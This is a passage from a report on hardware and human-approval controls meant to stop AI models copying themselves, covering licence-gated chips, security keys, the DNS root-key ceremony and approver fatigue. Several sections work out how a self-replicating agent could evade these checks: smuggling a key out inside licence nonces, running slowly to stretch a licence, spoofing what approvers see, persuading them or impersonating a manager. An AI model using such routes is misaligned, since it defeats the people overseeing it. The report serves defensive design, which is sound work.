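The quorum proposal also requires encrypted training, which is much less advanced. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while its weights and data stayed encrypted. Ten passes through 4,800 images took about 49 minutes and gave 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for ordinary training. The network had fewer than 7,000 weights, less than a millionth as many as Llama 3 8B, and a single person held the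 key. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) says that encrypted training of deep networks "remains largely underexplored".

A faster alternative is to split the program itself among several computers, each of which calculates with random-looking fragments. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI*, posted in July 2026, demonstrates this method, called secure multi-party computation, on a simple simulation of cells on a grid. The simulation ran about three times slower than normal. A language model would probably slow down more, because the computers must exchange messages whenever they multiply two hidden numbers. The method also fails if enough of the computers combine their fragments. In the three-party example, any two can recover the secret this way, so an AI that took over two of the machines could obtain its own weights.

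For now, a trusted execution environment is the practical substitute for both FHE and the obfuscated controller because it runs at close to normal speed. However, the developer then has to trust the chip.

### Quantum copy-protection

Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, a fact known as the no-cloning theorem. In quantum copy-protection, a developer would encode a program in such a state so that its holder could run it but not produce two working versions.

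Christiano's quantum variant uses the theorem only to replace the counter device. A quantum computer holds a secret that the obfuscated controller knows but nobody outside can duplicate. Before each step, the quantum computer must irreversibly change the secret and prove it has done so. An operator who restored an old snapshot would no longer have the matching secret. Christiano gave the scheme at least an 85% chance of working, but said it still needed new ideas and analysis. It would not protect copies made before the secret was set up, and it would fail against an attacker with a quantum computer big enough to run the whole mind.

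Recent proofs concern messages, which are simpler than programs. In unclonable encryption, someone who intercepts an encrypted message cannot turn it into two versions that both become readable once the key is released. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that in July 2026 Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof that an efficient scheme can achieve this with strong security and no unproven assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan independently posted a proof of the same result about three hours later, and both papers credit the same AI model with the central idea. The result covers a single bit sent once, and two specialists found the proofs convincing, though neither paper had been peer reviewed.

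Copy-protection for programs, even if it is proven secure, also cannot stop someone from training an imitation on a program's outputs, because no-cloning does not apply to the imitation.

No-cloning does not protect a weights file, because the file consists of ordinary bits that anyone with access can read and copy. Storing those bits in a quantum device as plain zeros and ones would not change this. Unclonable encryption could protect the file in transit, but the first person to decrypt it could copy the decrypted file without limit. To benefit from no-cloning, a developer would need a quantum computer that could run the model without ever turning the weights back into ordinary bits.

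## Chips that stop without a fresh licence

Guarding a developer's own weights does not stop an agent from installing an open-weight model. A chip that needed a licence would stop running any model once the licence expired. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes such a chip circuit by circuit. Its main aim is to make large numbers of stolen or smuggled chips useless, but it also gives loss of control over AI as a reason for an off-switch.

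### From nonce to licence

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI processor. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. It works in five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its operation is off.
2. The block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
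3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops until it receives another licence.

The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send it a stop command if its location is unknown. Its owner could disconnect it from the internet and shield it from radio signals. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, since the owner controls what information reaches the device. An AI agent that had taken over the host computer could also block a stop command, but it couldn't forge a licence.

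An old licence is useless because each nonce has 128 bits and is very unlikely to repeat. Even after a million chips with 10,000 blocks each had used two licences per block every day for five years, the chance that a new nonce would match an earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25.

The block contains only a public key, so an attacker who scans the chip finds no secret to steal. But without a secret, the block also can't prove which chip it belongs to. The owner of a smuggled chip could pass its nonces to the authoriser through an approved customer's account, and so could an agent that had stolen the account's password. Another type of block in Petrie's paper builds each nonce from a permanent serial number and a count of the licences already used, which would let the authoriser refuse serial numbers it doesn't recognise.

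### Why thousands of blocks

A defender usually has to protect everything, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Petrie's design tries to reverse this. A chip's calculations go wrong if even part of it stops working, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Petrie gives no price. The silicon would probably cost less than the engineering, because designers would have to fit the blocks in without slowing the chip and make sure a faulty block didn't lock out a legitimate owner. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly guess that AI developers would consider an extra 1% to 2% on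 the cost of a data centre a significant burden, or 5% if regulations required it.

Petrie considers attacks on the chip and on the system that issues licences. Most of the attacks on the chip require a person with laboratory equipment, which matters if the attacker is an AI:

| Attack | Petrie's defence | Could an AI try it with software alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse an old licence | A new nonce for each licence | Yes |
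| Run calculations that avoid the blocks | Check that several blocks control every path through the chip | Yes |
| Disturb the chip with a laser or a voltage change so that it skips a check | Thousands of separate circuits that make their checks at random times | Not with a laser, but perhaps by changing the voltage |
| Edit the circuits with a beam of ions | Circuits too small for most such tools, and thousands of edits per chip | No |
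| Plant a flaw during design or manufacture | Audit the design and dissect a sample of finished chips | Only with access to the design files |
| Steal the signing key | A quorum of key holders, hardware security modules, and different keys for different batches of chips | Yes, if it can reach a system that uses the key |

Petrie wants to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A self-replicating model may need far fewer, since Qwen ran on two in Palisade's tests. An attack too expensive to repeat on 10,000 chips might be affordable on two. An AI without human help would do better to target the signing key or the people who approve its use.

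In case someone breaks the signature method, Petrie suggests adding some blocks that use no cryptography. The factory would store 10,000 secret bits in each of these blocks and give the authoriser a copy. Each nonce would specify 50 bits, and a valid licence would have to supply them. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the secret. Petrie estimates that the eavesdropper would then need 2^25 guesses to forge a licence, or about a year at one guess a second.

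That estimate looks too high. The attacker has a one-half chance of knowing each requested bit and an even chance of guessing it otherwise, so they get each bit right with probability 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million. If the block issues a new nonce after every failed guess, the attack takes about 20 days on average. A larger secret would restore the security margin.

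### Approving a chip or approving a model

A plain licence lets a chip run any model. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's server and installs a copy of Qwen. The company's chips have valid licences, so they will run the copy. If every chip needed a licence, any working machine the agent found would already have one. Someone who discovered the copy could ask the authoriser to stop renewing the licences, but this would also stop the company's own work.

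The hardware has to distinguish one model from another to stop only the copy. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposed a second processor on each device to check whether the workload follows certain rules. One rule could require the device to encrypt a model's weights so that only particular approved devices could use them. The later reports call this a guarantee processor and propose sealing it in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. In one version, all data and instructions for the chip have to pass through the guarantee processor. The chosen authorities could change the rules with a signed update. Owners would have to install updates, perhaps every three months, or their chips would stop.

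It is hard to recognise a model from its calculations. Large models run on many chips at once, and each chip on its own may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to check a workload:

- The device keeps detailed logs for human auditors.
- Software tries to classify the work from its code and patterns of use.
- The developer declares the calculations, and the guarantee processor checks that the chip performs those and no others.
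- The chip accepts work only through a software framework with a limited set of commands.

Logs would reveal an unauthorised copy only after it had run, and an agent might disguise its work to fool a classifier. Declarations and restricted frameworks are better suited to a gate because the chip can refuse anything outside them. But an agent that controlled the machine could also write the declaration, so the processor would have to check the weights themselves against a list. A list of forbidden models would be easy to evade, since changing a single weight gives the file a different hash. A list of approved models avoids this, but someone would have to approve every new version a developer trains.

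Petrie and colleagues use the term "controlled deployment" for rules that limit which devices may run a model and with what safeguards. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which the guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority before sending data to a list of devices. If a human had to give that permission, a model could not move its own weights to a new machine without approval, even if it fully controlled the software on the old one. The device would also have to encrypt the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take about 3% of an H100's computing power for the fast links between chips and 11% for all traffic to and from its memory.

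A workload rule would do much less against open-weight models. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular models as safe, so that most chips meant for running models would not need a licence. If authorities signed Qwen, a self-replicating agent could use it on any of those chips. The guarantee processor could identify the weights but not what the agent was doing with the output. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws, which looks the same whether someone wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

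They also consider always letting small groups of chips run without a fresh licence, because criminals could find that much computing power elsewhere. Two processors running Qwen would very likely qualify. The exemption makes sense if the danger is a huge training run, but it would also cover the agents that have copied themselves in experiments.

### Licences for 100,000 chips

Suppose an authoriser oversees 100,000 chips and issues licences that last 30 days. About 3,300 licences would come up for renewal each day. Petrie's design requires a separate signature for every block, so at 10,000 blocks per chip the authoriser would need 33 million signatures a day. Computers would have to produce them, and people would approve them in batches, perhaps one list a day for each data centre. Someone who approves 3,300 chips at once is unlikely to notice one that shouldn't be there. *Resourced Authority*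 (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the signing key as the governing authority. With batches this large, some of that authority would pass to the software that draws up the list.

Shorter licences limit how long a chip can run after the authoriser stops renewing its licence, but they make an outage in the approval system more damaging. The table assumes that each chip renews when its licence ends and that the end dates are spread evenly.

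| Length of licence | Renewals per day | Longest that a cut-off chip runs at full use | Chips stopped by a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3,333 | 30 days | 10,000 |
| 7 days | 14,286 | 7 days | 42,857 |
| 1 day | 100,000 | 1 day | 100,000 |

Renewing licences early would protect chips from short outages, but it would also let each chip run for longer if the authoriser later stopped renewing its licence.

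Each replication in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes. Even with one-day licences, an agent could make 24 copies in succession, at an hour each, before the first chip stopped. Licences therefore limit how long an outbreak lasts rather than prevent it. The authoriser also has to know which chips to cut off, or else stop renewing all of them.

An agent could make a licence last longer by working slowly. Petrie's blocks count operations, so a 30-day allowance lasts 30 days only at full use. An agent that used the chip a tenth as much could run for 300 days if the power stayed on. A licence that expires on a fixed date requires a trustworthy clock, which the designs with a guarantee processor include.

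A chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so every restart needs a new licence. If each chip restarted once a week, the authoriser would receive about 14,300 requests a day, even though the licences were meant to last 30 days. After a blackout, a whole data centre would have to wait for approval, however long its licences were meant to last. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that staff have time to restore a broken connection, and that owners could send nonces by satellite or carry them on a disk.

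The nonces could also help an agent get information out of an isolated data centre. Petrie expects each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of them and notes that operators may worry about leaks. Because encrypted data looks the same as random numbers, an agent that controlled the software collecting the nonces could replace two of them with an encrypted 32-byte key. Those two blocks would get no valid licence until new requests were made for them, but the key would already have left the data centre.

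An expired licence could also slow a chip instead of stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a complete shutdown also stops harmless work. They simulated an Nvidia A100 processor and restricted different parts of its memory system. Adding delays to one shared store of fast memory slowed a model's text generation by 80% but hardly affected how fast it read a prompt. Shrinking that store mainly slowed prompt reading instead. Throttling would make an outage less disruptive, but an agent running at a fifth of its normal speed could still replicate.

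### Chips already in use

A licence requirement built into new chips doesn't restrict older ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add such hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment.

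Self-replication would remain possible for longer, because a chip too old to train a leading model can still run a smaller one. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If this continued and every new chip needed a licence, the unlicensed share would fall to a quarter in 20 months and to about 6% in 40. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes this decline in share as chips with governance features spread. A falling share would help a government limit huge training runs. For an agent looking for two processors, the number of unlicensed chips matters more than their share, and that number falls only when chips break or their owners retire them.

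An update to firmware, the low-level code built into a device, could add a licence requirement to some chips already sold. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, thought this might take less than a year. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary protections, including a check that rejects altered or outdated firmware. Each licence in this design is valid for one chip and a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, about a week of work at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

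The chip could store several of these licences and restart without requesting a new one, but its owner could then hoard them and keep the chip running after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie suggests that, before supplying new licences, regulators ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

A firmware update is also weaker than built-in circuits. An attacker with physical access may be able to load unauthorised code by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature. The manufacturer would have to sign the update, and owners would have to install it. Petrie proposes requiring the update by law, or making warranties and future purchases depend on it. These measures would influence large companies more than anyone who wanted unlicensed chips.

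None of this covers cheap consumer devices such as the Android TV boxes in Anthropic's experiments. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only the AI that needs the most computing power, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for people who stockpile consumer graphics processors.

### Prototypes and chip-security bills

Petrie's security blocks exist only on paper, with no prototype or simulation. The 2024 memo on flexible guarantees expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a processor's power use in fine detail, which could help identify what type of work it is doing but does not enforce a rule. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering, including both the embedded blocks and the guarantee processor, as "requires R&D". He notes that the blocks have no single protective boundary,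 while a guarantee processor is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip by handling all its traffic.

The enclosure is also difficult to design, because it has to keep tools out while releasing up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. A few sealed devices for storing cryptographic keys hold the highest American security rating, and nobody has publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation-state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

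American lawmakers have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and that the bill did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Under the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require some security mechanism on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries within a year of enactment. Periodic inspections could satisfy the rule, but Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they knew was coming.

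The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, as reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

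Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which had yet to pass. That week, Nvidia said it would require foreign customers that rent out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the processors' locations for government audits.

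Tracking could reveal that a chip had gone to a forbidden country, but it would not detect an AI that copied itself onto a chip that stayed in place. The bill also would not require chips to stop working without a licence. It tells the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and that study could consider licences.

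## Security keys, biometrics and the people who approve

Key servers and licensed chips can block a model from running until a human signs a request. The human would normally sign with a security key, a hardware token unlocked by a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. These devices are cheap and their cryptography is strong, so an AI that wanted a signature would do better to target the fingerprint check, the screen that displays the request, or the person who reads it.

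### What a fingerprint can do

People leave fingerprints on the things they touch, so a fingerprint isn't a secret, and nobody can replace one that has been copied. If a gate accepted a scan sent over a network as proof of approval, an agent that had recorded the scan could send it again.

In a sound design, the scan stays inside the device. The device compares the scan with a stored reference and, if they match, signs with its private key. The server checks only the signature. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body for login security. Its certification standard, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), requires this local matching for any biometric sensor it certifies in a security key or phone. An owner who loses the device can cancel its key and register a new key with the same finger.

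No two scans of a finger are identical, so every sensor makes mistakes. The standard limits how often a device may accept the wrong person, reject the right one, or accept a fake, such as a moulded finger:

| Certification level | Wrong person accepted | Right person rejected | Fake accepted | People in the matching test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 1% | 7% | 15% | 25 |
| BioLevel 1+ | 0.01% | 5% | 15% | 245 |
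| BioLevel 2 | 1% | 7% | 7% | 25 |
| BioLevel 2+ | 0.01% | 5% | 7% | 245 |

These figures come from the standard's table, which is more likely to be right than its text, where the 0.01% limit applies to levels 2 and 2+. Twenty-five people form only 300 pairs, too few to establish an error rate of 1 in 10,000, while 245 people form nearly 30,000. American federal guidelines have also moved from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, Biometric Update reports.

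The rate for accepting the wrong person covers only impostors who present their own finger and make no effort to deceive. The FIDO Alliance warns that this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack, so the figures for fakes matter more here. A device may allow five tries before it asks for a PIN. If the tries were independent, a fake that works 7% of the time would succeed within five tries about 30% of the time, and one that works 15% of the time would succeed about 56% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, since a fake that fails once is likely to fail again.

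An AI agent can't press a moulded finger onto a sensor, so it would have to recruit someone who can reach the approver's device. Face checks over a network are easier to attack with software alone. The FIDO Alliance certifies these checks separately and allows them to accept up to 7% of any one kind of fake. It added deepfake videos to its attack tests in 2023. An agent that controlled the approver's computer could bypass the camera by feeding a generated video directly into the software. The standard defines detection of such attacks, but its table of pass marks has no entry for them. A face or voice that arrives over a network should therefore not count as approval.

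### What a security key signs

Before anyone can approve a copy, the approver's security key creates a key pair and gives the public half to the server that guards the weights. An approval could then work like this:

1. The server sends a challenge made from a nonce and a hash of the request, which might name a model, a machine and an end date.
2. The approver's computer adds the server's address and passes a hash of the result to the security key.
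3. The security key waits for a touch, and checks the fingerprint if it has a sensor.
4. The key signs the hash, along with a record of which server the signature is for and whether it verified the user or only detected a touch.
5. The server checks the signature, the nonce and the record before it releases anything.

This stops several attacks that work against passwords. A remote agent can't touch the key, a recorded signature fails because the nonce has changed, and a signature collected by a fake website fails because it is tied to the wrong server.

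Most security keys have no screen, so the approver reads the request on a computer. The key receives only a hash, which people can't read. An agent that controls the computer can display a request to restart an old machine while sending the key the hash of a request to add a new one. The resulting signature is valid, but it proves only that someone touched the key, not what they thought they were approving.

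Thieves used this gap in February 2025 to take about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The exchange required several people to sign large transfers, but the thieves had altered the web page where the signers reviewed them. The signers saw a routine transfer and approved a different one. Requiring several signers offered little protection because they all relied on the same compromised page.

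### The signing ceremony for the internet's root key

The internet's domain name system (DNS) has had a human gate of this kind since 2010. DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The chain of signatures starts with a single root key. IANA, which manages the internet's central registries, keeps this key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. Four signing ceremonies a year alternate between the two sites, according to slides by Filip.

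The root key's narrow job is to sign the keys that the company Verisign uses to sign the top-level list of internet domains. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends IANA the public keys for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). One ceremony covers the whole quarter, which is divided into nine slots of about ten days each.

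APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes how participants collect the equipment. A ceremony administrator and a witness enter the safe room with the outside officers and the person who can open the first safe. Each officer opens a deposit box, which also requires the administrator's key, and takes out a smart card in a tamper-evident bag. The participants compare the bag's serial number with the record from the last ceremony. Everyone then leaves, and the access system enforces a short delay before the administrator and witness return with the person who can open the second safe, which holds the hardware security module (HSM) and a laptop.

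At least three of seven officers must supply their cards to activate the HSM and must stay while it is active. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from organisations unconnected with IANA, its parent body ICANN, or Verisign. The officers never handle the root key. ICANN staff do the signing by following a step-by-step script, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains.

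Biometrics are used only at the doors. Schneier (2020), in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*, quotes a press report of fingerprint and retinal scans, while the podcast Found in the Machine describes a palm scanner. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires several forms of authentication, including a tamper-resistant token, but doesn't mention biometrics. Every smart card has the PIN 11223344, which IANA publishes, but an impostor would still have to get a card out of a locked box in front of witnesses.

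### Backups, a jammed safe and a pandemic

The root key leaves an HSM only for backup or distribution, and only in encrypted form. For older HSMs, IANA puts encrypted copies on two smart cards for each site. For newer ones, it clones the key onto two backup HSMs per site. Another key protects these copies. IANA splits that key into seven shares, any five of which can reconstruct it. The people who hold the shares must prove once a year that they still have them.

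IANA moves a new root key between sites before using it. Staff in trusted roles carry the backups in sealed bags, and if anyone loses track of one on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. Once the key is in use, no device that holds it may leave the secure sites. A developer could apply the same rule to the key for a model's weights, distributing the backups first and encrypting the weights only after every backup had arrived.

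On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, maintenance staff in California found they couldn't open one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the fault didn't threaten the contents. A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock, and The Register (2020) called it the ceremony's first delay in ten years. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, said in a comment under Schneier's post that staff had been opening the safe to replace that lock. On 15 February, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, three days and three hours late. APNIC later called it a two-day delay.

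A delay of a few days made no difference because IANA works about a quarter ahead. The pandemic was a greater threat because, without another ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July 2020, according to Domain Incite (2020). IANA met in April with as few people as possible and planned to produce enough signatures for three quarters. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four outside representatives sent in the keys to their deposit boxes and staff stood in for them. The ceremony went ahead, but that day staff held the keys of the outsiders who were supposed to be an independent check on them.

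In an emergency, the staff could also drill open the deposit boxes, tear the bags and use the cards (Internet Society, 2015). The outside officers are there to check for signs of this and report them. Every door has emergency keys, but using one always sets off an alarm, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025). The ceremony therefore relies partly on detection to guard against insiders. Detection suits a root key, which IANA could replace after a break-in, but it is less reassuring for a model that might have copied itself by the time anyone inspects the bags.

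### What a model developer could borrow

The ceremony works largely because it is rare, scripted and public. IANA scheduled four and a half hours for the one on 12 November 2026, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the script, the logs and the footage from three cameras for anyone to check. IANA was still replacing the root key, and the logs show separate signings for continuing the change and for backing out of it in case something went wrong.

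A developer could approve new machines in the same way, on a fixed schedule, with a script, outside witnesses and a second site. It could also copy the rule that no signature from the root key may be valid for more than 21 days, so the effect of a mistake ends by itself. Permission to run a model on a machine could then expire as a chip licence does.

Publicity is harder to copy, because a company would not want to broadcast where it keeps its weights, but outside auditors could watch instead. IANA also only needs to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, while a developer whose servers had failed would want replacements the same day.

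The largest difference is what people have to decide. Participants in the root ceremony need to confirm that the keys come from Verisign, which is a question with a definite answer. Someone approving a new copy of a model has to judge whether the copy should exist and whether the stated reason for it is true. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear in the related case of AI systems that improve themselves. A ceremony can make an approval hard to forge and easy to audit, but it can't supply those criteria.

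### How many approvals people can give

Suppose a company's customers start 30,000 agents an hour, and each start requires someone to spend ten seconds touching a security key. That is 300,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to occupy 83 people without pause. Covering the whole day in eight-hour shifts would take 250 people, and each would touch a key 2,880 times a shift, which is too fast for anyone to read the requests.

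The gate therefore belongs on new machines and exports of weights, not on instances. The developer can end an extra session by switching the machine off, but can't do that to a copy on an outside machine. As with a list of permitted chips, approvers would also have far fewer requests to read. If a developer added 100 machines a week and three people each spent ten minutes reviewing each machine, the work would take 50 person-hours a week, little more than one full-time job. Approving machines in large batches would save time but would have the same weakness as batch licences for chips.

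### How carefully people review

The best recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which arrive less often and obviously affect the result. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but people evidently do read requests that seem worth their attention.

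Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the problem "approval fatigue".

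According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which lets users avoid the prompts altogether. A gate on copying must not let its approvers switch off the checks, because the busiest of them will do so.

More signatures don't make up for poor attention. If three people had to sign each request, and each caught a dangerous one 13.6% of the time, they would still pass about 64% of dangerous requests. Stopping 90% would take 16 such approvers. These figures assume that the approvers' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic because a request that fools one person is likely to fool another.

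The automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the human testers caught six of those, or about 5%, which was even lower than their overall rate. A person who reviews requests after such a filter may also trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias, and sign a request because the software marked it as safe. It would be better for the software to reject requests itself and never recommend approval.

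### An AI that persuades or impersonates

Fatigue is a problem even when nobody is trying to deceive the approver, but an AI that wanted to replicate might write the request, invent the reason for it and answer the approver's questions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real-money donations as professional canvassers. Giving to a cause is different from signing for a server against company rules, so the result doesn't show how often an approver would give in, but it undermines the assumption that a trained professional would win an argument with the AI.

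The rules for the root key show how much this could matter. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles. IANA designed these combinations so that, if 5% of trusted people were dishonest, the chance of a group able to misuse the key would be less than one in a million. The table simplifies this calculation to one administrator and one witness, then raises the share of people who would go along with an improper request to 30%, a figure chosen for illustration.

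| Barrier | People needed | Chance of failure at 5% | Chance of failure at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe room | The administrator and the witness | 0.25% | 9% |
| Two safes | One of two controllers for each safe | 0.95% | 26% |
| HSM | Three of seven officers | 0.38% | 35% |
| All three | Seven people | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 121 |

The protection falls by a factor of more than 90,000, even though 70% of the people would still refuse. The calculation also treats each person's decision as independent, but an AI could present the same false emergency to all seven, and those who believed it would all approve.

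An agent could more simply impersonate a manager, calling an approver in the manager's voice to ask for an urgent signature. The approver's security key would not prevent this, because the real approver would be the one touching it. Requiring the manager to sign the request as well would mean that a familiar voice was not enough. An agent with a stolen account could still ask for the manager's signature, but it would have to deceive two people instead of one.

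### Tying an agent to a verified person

Some products aim to show that a real person is behind an online account or agent. World, for example, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and issues a credential that shows the holder is a distinct human. If an agent had to present such a credential to rent a server, it would need to get one from a willing or careless person. Models already had trouble with identity checks in AISI's RepliBench tests.

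A credential of this kind identifies who is responsible, but doesn't show whether that person approved a particular copy. If the owner lets an agent use the credential freely, the agent can present it for every machine it rents. The credential would work as a gate only if each use required a fresh action by the owner, which brings back the problems of fatigue and deception. Limiting the number of machines per person would help more. With a limit of five, an agent would have to find 200 people to rent 1,000 machines. These measures don't apply to machines that the agent breaks into.

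De la Morena Marzalo proposes a more ambitious link, called "critical capability gating", for fields where physical harm is irreversible. An AI's most dangerous abilities would depend on a continuously verified connection to a responsible human, and would shrink in steps as that connection weakened. The proposal is a conceptual framework by a single author, and its abstract reports no tests and doesn't mention self-replication. Enforcing it would take hardware like that in the designs for licensed chips. A continuous link would also need someone's attention for as long as the AI ran, unless a device confirmed the person's presence automatically, which wouldn't show that they were paying attention.

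### Making the human step stronger

A trusted display, which is a security key with its own small screen, would close the gap that the Bybit thieves used. The key receives the readable request, displays it and computes the hash itself. An agent that controlled the approver's computer could then withhold a request but couldn't disguise it. The screen suits a short request, such as one that names one model, one numbered machine and an end date, but approvers are unlikely to read a page of technical settings on it. The display also can't show whether machine 417 is in the developer's building.

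A quorum is more useful if its members see different evidence. One approver could check the physical inventory, another could ask the team that supposedly needs the machine, and a third could check the software version. An agent would then have to falsify all three pieces of evidence, instead of one page that everyone reads. The members should also work for different managers, and ideally for different organisations, as the officers at the root ceremony do.

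Delaying approvals would remove the advantage of faking an emergency. If an approval took effect only after 24 hours and everyone in the quorum was notified, any one of them could cancel it in the meantime. The delay would also slow recovery from real failures, though a developer could reduce this problem by approving spare machines in advance. The developer would then have to guard the spares as closely as the machines in use, because an agent could start a copy on one without further approval.

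Software can act as another independent reviewer, but it needs testing against deliberate attacks. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's automated check with synthetic examples, and after Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. An agent that could try many requests would eventually get one past a filter with that miss rate, so repeated rejections should lock the agent out and alert someone. The reviewer also shouldn't be another instance of the model requesting the copy, since the two might share a goal or a blind spot. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

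Developers can also test their approvers by slipping fake requests for unauthorised machines into the normal queue, as Anthropic slipped dangerous commands into its testers' prompts, and recording how many each person catches. If approvers caught only 5%, the developer would know that human approval had become a formality, and could cut the number of requests or replace the approvers before an AI exploited the weakness.

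## Rules that forbid copying without human approval

A developer can choose its approvers carefully and test them, but its competitors don't have to. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a rule for all developers that would forbid AI systems from copying themselves without human approval. They were meeting in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of conferences on extreme risks from AI. Their statement listed the rule first among five "red lines" that no AI system should cross.

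### The Beijing statement

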